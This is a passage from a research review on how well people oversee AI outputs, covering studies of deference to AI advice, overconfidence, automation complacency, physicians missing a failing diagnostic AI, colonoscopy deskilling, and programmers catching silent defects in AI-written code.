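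Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups showed equal algorithm aversion, failing to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials where the first answer already agreed with the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials in total, and the analysis has 516. A person who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The experiment gives good evidence that cadets followed bad advice less often, but it doesn't show whether the two groups were equally willing to take good advice.

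### Training, selection or age?

Age explains little of the difference, since the researchers matched the groups on it and both averaged 22 or 23. AI background is a more obvious possible explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets are further along the curve towards accurate judgement of AI. But in their regression, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice (the coefficient was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.116), while being a cadet did. That regression fits a straight line, so it could miss an effect that rises and then falls as AI background increases.

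The original curve does not clearly predict the cadets' behaviour either. With the original weights, their average scores for knowledge, familiarity and experience combine to about 0.39, very near the peak of the fitted curve. Based on that curve, cadets should have switched more often than the public, but they switched about half as often. The simple averages fit better because they show that switching has already declined by the time the combined score reaches 0.39.

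Selection could explain much of the difference. West Point chooses its students, and they were much better than the public at identifying aircraft. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex and attitudes to AI, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The groups also differed in nationality, and the public took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had come into common use.

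Training is also a plausible explanation, since West Point teaches all cadets about AI and about making decisions with machines. But that left no untrained cadets to compare them with, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause. Testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would help separate the effects of training from those of selection.

Cadets were also harder to sway than the public when the adviser was human, which suggests that the cause was not specific to AI. They switched in 6.1% of rounds with a human analyst and 6.5% with an AI, compared with 11.1% and 12.1% for the public. (A summary table in the paper gives higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but a similar ratio.) Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between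 the two. Military training might teach people to ask how well equipment has been tested, or cadets may have read the instructions more carefully.

### Do people who rate their AI knowledge highly misjudge their own work?

Familiarity could also make overseers too sure of their results. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, using logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026).

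In the first of two studies, 246 people in the United States answered 20 questions with access to ChatGPT-4o, which they had to message at least once per question. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and people in an earlier study who had no AI averaged 9.45.

They then filled in a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. In a second study, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment and added a group without AI. The table shows how questionnaire scores correlated with three outcomes among people who used AI, with the first study's figure before the second's.

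| Self-rated AI literacy | Overestimating one's score | Actual score | More confident when right than when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 / 0.20 | −0.06 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.21 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.03 / −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.05 / −0.15 |

In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding highly overestimated their scores more, but the link was weak. The average person overestimated their score by about 3.5 to 4 questions out of 20, and someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated by roughly 0.7 of a question more. In the second study, these people's confidence was also a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, though the first study did not clearly find this. This second problem matters more for oversight, because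 an overseer needs to know which answers to check again.

The middle column comes closest to measuring error-catching. ChatGPT got about six questions in 20 wrong, so a participant who spotted its mistakes could have scored well above it. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no relation to the score. The self-declared experts seem to have performed about as well as everyone else and differed only in rating their own results more highly. But a total score can hide differences in how often people caught errors and how often they rejected correct answers.

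Fernandes and colleagues write in their abstract that people with "more technical knowledge of AI" judged themselves less precisely. But their questionnaire asked people to rate their own knowledge and did not test it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, researcher Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. A simpler explanation is that people who overrate their understanding of AI also overrate their logic.

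The second study could have tested this, but the researchers gave the literacy questionnaire only to the people who used AI. If self-rated experts had overestimated their scores just as much without AI, the link would have had nothing to do with AI. Overall, the group without AI overestimated its score by about as much as the group with AI, by an average of 3.9 questions compared with 3.8.

People who work with AI do not always overestimate themselves. On average, participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* did better than they predicted, with or without AI.

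### The Dunning–Kruger effect and the case against it

Horowitz and Kahn call their curve a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Koch's explanation in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) is that a person needs the same skill to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so people who lack the skill can't tell that they lack it.

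Critics reply that most people's tendency to overrate themselves and regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as low ability, and a very high score some good luck as well as high ability, so a separate measure, such as a person's own estimate, will tend to be less extreme.

An example shows how large an effect these two facts can have. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test has the same ability, and they get 10 right on average but all guess that they got 12. Their scores differ only by luck, and a researcher sorts them into quarters by score.

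| Quarter | Average score | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.2 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Second | 9.3 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Third | 10.7 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Highest | 12.8 | 12 | −0.8 |

This looks just like the Dunning–Kruger effect, yet nobody in the example is less skilled or less self-aware than anybody else.

The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation. A better test estimates ability separately from luck and asks whether self-estimates follow ability as closely as they should. Fernandes and colleagues did this with a model that has one number for general optimism, b, and another for how loosely self-estimates follow ability, σ:

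expected share correct = Φ(θ)

expected self-estimate = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is a person's ability, and Φ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. If σ is 1, the only bias in people's estimates is one they all share. If σ is above 1, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate their ability by more than the shared bias would explain.

For the 3,543 people in the earlier study without AI, σ was 1.78 and b was 0.23. On average, someone of low ability (θ = −1) would get 3.2 of 20 questions right but estimate 6.7, while someone of high ability (θ = 1) would get 16.8 right and estimate 15.1. This suggests that the effect is more than an artefact of sorting people by score, at least in this task. For people using ChatGPT, σ was 1.01, so the effect had disappeared, though people still generally overestimated their scores. In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and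 1.13 with it.

That does not mean AI made weak reasoners more self-aware. Most participants relied heavily on the same chatbot, and their scores bunched around 14, leaving little difference in ability for their self-estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues say that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware.

### Does overconfidence make people ignore AI?

An overconfident overseer might defer too little to an AI, because people who think highly of their own judgement have less reason to take advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this on 249 online participants. They answered logic questions alone, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right. The table gives average results for the first set.

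| | Underestimated themselves | Were accurate | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people with inflated views of their own performance rely too little on AI. The last row, which they emphasise less, shows that resisting an AI is different from catching its errors. Overestimators resisted the AI most overall, but they were the least likely to keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The difference between them and the accurate group was not significant, however.

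However, the critics' objection applies strongly here. The researchers grouped people by comparing their estimated and actual scores on six questions, then compared how the groups had handled those same questions. Ignoring good advice lowered a person's score, which made that person more likely to count as an overestimator. Ignoring the AI could therefore have created the apparent overconfidence, even if overconfidence didn't lead anyone to ignore the AI.

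A later result in the same experiment may have a similar cause. Some participants got feedback on their mistakes between the two sets of questions. Among those who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% in the first set to 55% in the second. He and colleagues suggest that the feedback made them overconfident or put them off the AI. But people who score better than they expected have often been lucky, and luck doesn't carry over to the next six questions. If luck explains the fall, underestimators who got no feedback should show it too. Across all participants, feedback had no significant effect on accuracy in the second set.

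He and colleagues also measured how much participants liked engaging with technology. It did not predict how much they trusted the AI.

### Does the objection apply to a curve in behaviour?

Most of this criticism does not apply to Horowitz and Kahn's curve. They measured AI background with a survey and deference with the aircraft task, so bad luck on the quiz would not by itself change how often a person switched. Random errors in the index would mix up people with different backgrounds and probably make the hump look flatter than it is. But much of the index is self-reported, so some of the people in the middle may be beginners who overrated themselves.

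A bigger problem is that a hump in behaviour does not show overconfidence caused it. Horowitz and Kahn did not ask people how well they thought they understood AI, so they could not check whether those in the middle overrated their understanding. They measured self-confidence by the practice score, which concerns aircraft rather than AI. Other explanations would also produce a rise at the low end. For instance, people who hurry through a survey may report little experience of AI and leave their first answers unchanged, so their lack of interest would look like aversion.

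Horowitz and Kahn fitted their curve only to rounds with AI advice, but the rounds with human advisers could serve as a check. If people in the middle of the index also switched most often for a human analyst, the index would be measuring something general, such as attention or openness to advice, and a little knowledge of AI would not be the danger. This is worth testing because the West Point cadets resisted both kinds of adviser about equally.

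### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) seems to suggest instead that the risk is greatest among people who know least about AI. The paper defines AI literacy as objective knowledge of AI, and receptivity as an inclination to use it. Data from several countries and six further studies showed that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it, although people in four surveys expected the opposite.

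According to Tully and colleagues, this is because people with little knowledge are more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does things that seem to need human qualities. The pattern changes for tasks that people don't associate with such qualities. Differences in how capable people think AI is do not explain the pattern. The researchers warn companies that explaining how AI works may make it less appealing.

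The finding by Tully and colleagues only partly conflicts with that of Horowitz and Kahn, whose participants with the least AI background deferred slightly less than those in the middle. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge of AI, which makes up only a fifth of Horowitz and Kahn's index of AI background. Most of that index measures exposure to AI, which people who are keen on AI presumably seek out.

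Whether people want to use AI or avoid it doesn't show how well they check its output. A translator who finds chatbots marvellous may still compare every sentence with the original, while a colleague who dislikes them may approve a translation without reading it closely because the deadline is in an hour. To learn whether awe of AI is related to the quality of oversight, a researcher would have to test both kinds of people on translations with deliberately inserted errors.

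Willingness does affect how many errors get through in total, because people who use AI more have more of its errors to catch:

errors let through = outputs used × AI's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI makes one error in every ten outputs. An enthusiast who uses it for 100 tasks and catches 80% of its errors lets two errors through. A sceptic who uses it for ten tasks and catches none lets only one through, even though the enthusiast is much better at catching errors.

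## Does long use of AI sharpen or dull the eye for its mistakes?

People who use an AI system a lot see more of its mistakes, so they have more chances to learn what those mistakes look like. They also see far more correct answers than mistakes, so they may come to think checking is a waste of time. A translator who has spent two years correcting a chatbot's drafts might know that it mangles idioms, but might also have stopped comparing every sentence with the original and become worse at translating without it. The first change would help the translator catch errors and the other two would hurt, so the translator's catch rate could rise or fall depending on their combined effect.

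Attention and skill probably decline at different speeds. Attention can lapse within minutes and return when something goes wrong, while a skill that has faded takes practice to rebuild. Good experimental evidence shows that people monitor reliable automation less closely, but the evidence that they lose the skill to check it is much weaker.

### Relaxing because the system is usually right

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Participants in a flight simulation had several tasks to do while automation monitored the aircraft's systems. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing when the automation failed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected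 failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

People could evidently see the failures when they looked, but they missed them because they were busy with something else. Most people who check AI output at work are also doing other things at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

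Even an overseer who pays full attention may catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves and its errors become rarer. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become more reluctant to report one.

Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be without any loss of ability. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the best criterion is

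c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that contain an error. The table applies this to an overseer with a d′ of 2 who checks 1,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs with an error | Best criterion, c | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 79 of 500 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 54 of 100 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 9 of 10 |

In the last row, the overseer catches only one error in ten but lets the fewest through, because the AI makes so few. A low catch rate after long use of a good system may therefore be a reasonable response to its record. It becomes dangerous if the system gets worse and the overseer doesn't notice. If the error rate rose from 1% to 10% and the overseer kept the old criterion, about 90 of the 100 errors would get through instead of 54.

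### Do physicians notice when an AI gets worse?

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system's recommendations. The researchers told them the system had scored 96% in validation, then edited its recommendations to get steadily worse over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong.

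| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Physicians' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 normal heart called abnormal | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 normal called abnormal, 1 abnormal called normal | Above the AI's, below physicians' unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 normal called abnormal, 2 abnormal called normal | Above the AI's, below physicians' unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 of each | 58% |

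Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and physicians rejected 58% of them. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Half the physicians, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise theirs. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from just adopting the AI's answer. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the physicians who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others, but that gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that forcing does harm.

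The accuracy of physicians' first, unaided answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the decline. Their final accuracy dropped below their unaided accuracy, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

At the start, deferring was sensible. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is

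(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89

To realise that this was no longer true, the physician would have had to notice that disagreements with the AI were becoming more common. With the same assumed accuracy, there would be about three in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and seven or eight in the last. But a disagreement shows only that either the physician or the AI is wrong, and the physicians were never told the correct diagnosis. Many seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell across the blocks, even though those answers were about as accurate as before.

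Physicians' years of work experience made no difference to the results. But the experiment covered 40 recordings, so it can't show what happens after years of using the same system. Schlicker and colleagues point out that real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and that physicians on a ward are tired and short of time.

### Learning to recognise AI writing

Experience with AI clearly can make people better at noticing some things. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of the first five people they hired, the four who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like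 the fifth's, and they did about as well.

The table shows results for 60 articles, half of them written by the chatbot model GPT-4o. The d′ values are calculated from the group averages.

| | Five frequent users | Four rare users or non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles detected | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 3.3% | About 52% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

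This is a huge difference in sensitivity, and the non-users were nearly as confident as the people who could do the task. Over all five rounds, the frequent users' majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The sample is tiny, and people who edit for a living may notice more about prose regardless of what they know about AI. But the researchers chose the last four frequent users for their background, before seeing their scores, so their success is less likely to be luck.

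Russell and colleagues gave no feedback during the task, but the frequent users had presumably received plenty before it, because someone who edits a chatbot's drafts knows that a chatbot wrote them. They had learned which words AI models overuse, while the non-users suspected any fancy word. The frequent users also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, whereas the non-users assumed the opposite.

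Some of this knowledge was specific to certain models. One frequent user who had never used Anthropic's Claude detected 80% of its articles but mistook 30% of the human-written ones for AI. Another caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. That person caught 17% when the researchers switched to OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none when they also prompted it to sound more human. The other four still did well, so experience remained useful with newer models, but the cues one person relied on had stopped working without warning.

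Spotting AI authorship is also a very different task from spotting AI error. Style runs through a whole article, so the reader gets dozens of clues, while an error may be a single wrong date in an otherwise accurate page, and the sentence containing it will probably read like those around it. An overseer usually knows already that an AI wrote the text and needs to know whether it is true. At most, recognising AI writing tells a reader such as a teacher or an editor which texts to check more closely.

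### Does it help to see the system fail?

If people relax because they rarely see failures, one remedy is to expose them to failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that signaled faults and diagnosed their causes. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid failed to signal. The researchers told the others only that failures might happen.

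Participants who had experienced silent alarms relied on the alarm less and made fewer errors of omission. But the experience had no effect on how carefully they checked the aid's diagnoses or how often they followed wrong ones. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The results still suggest that people learn to distrust the specific function they have seen fail, and that a general warning does less. The experiment also qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, since this training reduced one form of it.

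In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. They varied whether the tool failed one, three or five times, and whether it failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

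| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the 50-cent reward multiplied by the tool's success rate in the demonstration. People who saw more failures bid less, but only 6 cents less when the value of a try fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their ability to do so could have lowered all the bids and narrowed the differences. But even if they expected their own instructions to work only 60% as often as the tool did in the demonstration, the drop should have been 12 cents. People seem to have learned from the failures, but not enough, even though they saw the result of every attempt and then a summary.

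Average bids did not differ significantly between a tool that had failed on simple diagrams (23 cents) and one that had failed on complex diagrams (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple tasks to deter people more. However, an average over all the tasks can't show whether people learned *where* the tool fails. Someone who had learned that it fails on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average the same. Overseers need to know where a tool fails to decide which outputs to check.

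An exploratory analysis found one difference related to familiarity. Among people who had seen the tool fail on all five of the simplest diagrams, those who read or watched something about AI at least weekly bid 9 cents more than those who rarely or never did. The weekly group may have already known that AI can fail at easy things, or may have been more inclined to excuse the failures. The experiment did not test which group would have caught more of the tool's errors.

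### Does AI use erode the skill needed to check it?

An overseer who knows where a system tends to fail may still be unable to recognise a failure. *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that better AI could weaken oversight, because people stay competent by doing the work that the AI has taken over. For example, a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts may gradually become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

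The best-known evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

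The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. The AI was off, so these figures don't measure how often doctors catch its errors. But an AI system will miss some growths, and doctors will notice those only if they can find them unaided.

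The study was observational, and every centre adopted the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues could not test this because they had no record of how long doctors spent on each inspection.

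The patients may have differed too. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean. That might explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it explains less convincingly why they fell at all four.

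The decline was also very uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, the latter a drop small enough to be chance. The women account for about two thirds of the missing detections, so the overall result depends heavily on a few people. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most for cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

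Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may look less thoroughly when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may also redirect their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

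A Norwegian trial helps distinguish lost skill from changed habits. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
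|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. If AI had caused a lasting loss of skill, it should have shown up in the last column. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is removed. That would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill.

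The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. The interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the one in Poland. AI also did not improve these doctors' detection rates while they were using it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

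Sánchez classifies the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result from a single study or a design open to confounding. Sánchez also says existing evidence does not establish how large such effects are or how long they last. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and measure all the doctors' unaided detection over several years.

### What users find out about the errors

People with the same amount of experience can learn different things, depending on which errors they discover. When the colonoscopy system marks healthy tissue, the doctor can see at once that it is wrong. When both the system and the doctor miss a growth, nobody may find out until the patient develops cancer years later. Long use therefore teaches doctors much more about the system's false alarms than about its misses.

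Selective feedback of this kind also makes a system look better than it is. Suppose an AI gets 20 answers in 1,000 wrong and the user finds out about four of them. The AI is right 98% of the time, but the user sees it as right 99.6% of the time. Using it for another year won't correct that impression, because the user will go on missing the same share of its errors.

Experience is therefore most likely to help users catch errors when they learn the right answer soon after making a judgement, including for outputs they accepted. The physicians listening to heart sounds never got this feedback, and most did not notice that the AI was failing. Practice with known failures can provide it, though the life-support experiment suggests that the practice has to include each kind of failure the overseer needs to catch. Some work provides feedback naturally. A programmer who runs AI-written code may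 find out within seconds that it doesn't work, while a manager who reads an AI's summary instead of the full report may never discover what it left out.

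## Are experienced programmers better at finding faults in AI-written code?

Some mistakes in AI-written code show up as soon as someone runs it, because the program crashes or prints nonsense. With others, the program runs and passes its tests but gives a wrong answer only in unusual cases. To find those mistakes, a programmer has to suspect the unusual case and check it.

People who rate themselves as better Python programmers seem to find more of these quiet faults, but the evidence is from one small experiment, and a larger one showed no such pattern. Experience with AI tools has shown no clear effect in either direction, though the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

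### Faults that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to build short Python functions with an AI coding agent that wrote code straight into their file. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with an obvious failure, in an order that varied between people.

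Participants had to run a set of automatic checks before handing in each function. The correct code and the silently defective code both passed, while the obviously defective code failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%.

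| Self-rated Python proficiency | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

More proficient programmers tended to be better at resolving defects (correlation 0.34, p = 0.041). This makes sense because people who can't follow code will struggle to see what is wrong with it. One participant who accepted the agent's work said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." But the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

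Dissanayake and colleagues also asked about experience with agentic AI tools, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. This experience had no significant association with resolving defects (p > 0.48). They conclude that people who often delegate such tasks to AI were no more thorough or effective than people who rarely do.

### What can 36 people show?

The differences between the proficiency groups depend on very few defects. Each person faced two, so the beginners' 16.7% is two out of 12 and the advanced group's 57.1% is eight out of 14. The seven advanced programmers caught eight defects, so at least one of them caught both. If that person had missed both, the group's figure would have been 43%, close to the intermediate group's. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.60, so the true correlation could be strong or almost zero.

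The result for AI experience is even less informative. In a sample of 36, a p-value above 0.48 means the observed correlation was at most about 0.12 in either direction. If it was 0.12, the 95% interval would run from about −0.22 to 0.43. So a very strong effect is unlikely, but one as large as the estimate for Python proficiency is still possible. With 36 people, researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.34 nearly half the time. They would need about 66 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

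The experiment also doesn't show that programming skill matters *more* than AI experience. Only one of the two results was significant, but as with the Greek teachers, the difference between them may not be. In addition, the question about AI experience measured only how much people had used these tools, not how often they had caught the tools making mistakes.

The published results give no false-alarm rate for the correct code. That matters less here than in most experiments, because participants had to find and repair the actual fault to get credit, rather than just suspect one.

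### Why a generic check misses the fault

One task was to write a function that works out how much a member owes from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. Cancelled charges count for nothing, so the right rule is:

total = approved charges − refunds

The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them:

total = approved charges

The two rules agree whenever there are no refunds. The amounts below are invented.

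| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total | Does the test expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 | No |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 | No |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 | Yes |

The first test is generic and shows only that the function runs and adds correctly. The second checks for a real risk in the task, but not the one that caused the fault. Only the third, which includes a refund, exposes the defect, and twenty more tests without a refund would not expose it.

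Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71 cases.

| Stage reached | Cases | Cases that stopped before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 | 6 missed |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 missed, 2 resolved by other routes |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 missed |
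| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 missed |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 4 not fixed |

Few participants did no checking, so complacency, in the sense of not looking, explains only a small part of the problem. More than half of the 43 failures came from people who checked only in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

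Some participants had the agent check its own work. One asked it to write tests and then ran them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written tests often pass but are worse than human-written tests at detecting faults. If the agent's code is based on a wrong assumption about how refunds work, its tests may be based on the same assumption.

Writing a targeted test may sometimes be a result of spotting the fault, since a participant who had already noticed that the code ignored refunds would naturally test one. Telling overseers to write targeted tests may therefore not be enough. The researchers also did not break the stages down by proficiency, so it is unclear whether the advanced programmers chose better tests, understood the results better or were better at repairs.

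The kind of fault mattered at least as much as who was looking for it. Participants resolved the refund defect 75% of the time, but only one in 12 resolved a defect in a function that merged overlapping class times. That code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class ending at 10:00 with another starting at 10:00 in the same room. The same people could do well or badly on a test of overseers depending on which of these faults it included.

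### Confidence, feedback and visible failures

Participants missed the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they resolved it, so the ratings would have been almost useless for deciding which code to review again.

Time on task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the difference does not show that slower checking alone would help. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps reading and thinking.

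After the first round, everyone saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35), and the improvement remained significant after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks. People were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising the defects, and their confidence hardly changed.

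The feedback may have caused this improvement, but every group received it, so practice with the tasks could also be responsible. One participant who had failed a task said the failure suggested there might be "a trap in the questions." Such suspicion would help in the second round of an experiment but might not last through a month of ordinary work.

An obvious failure also seemed to make participants more vigilant, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after an obvious failure, but one of 11 (9%) when the AI completed a task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that renewed vigilance fades after a single success.

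Fading vigilance can't explain the whole contrast. People who met the silent defect before the obvious failure resolved it about 39% of the time. If the effect of a warning simply wore off, performance should return to roughly that level, not fall to 9%. The 9% also comes from just six people, because each participant had the same order of conditions in both rounds, and those six may have been weaker at the task from the start.

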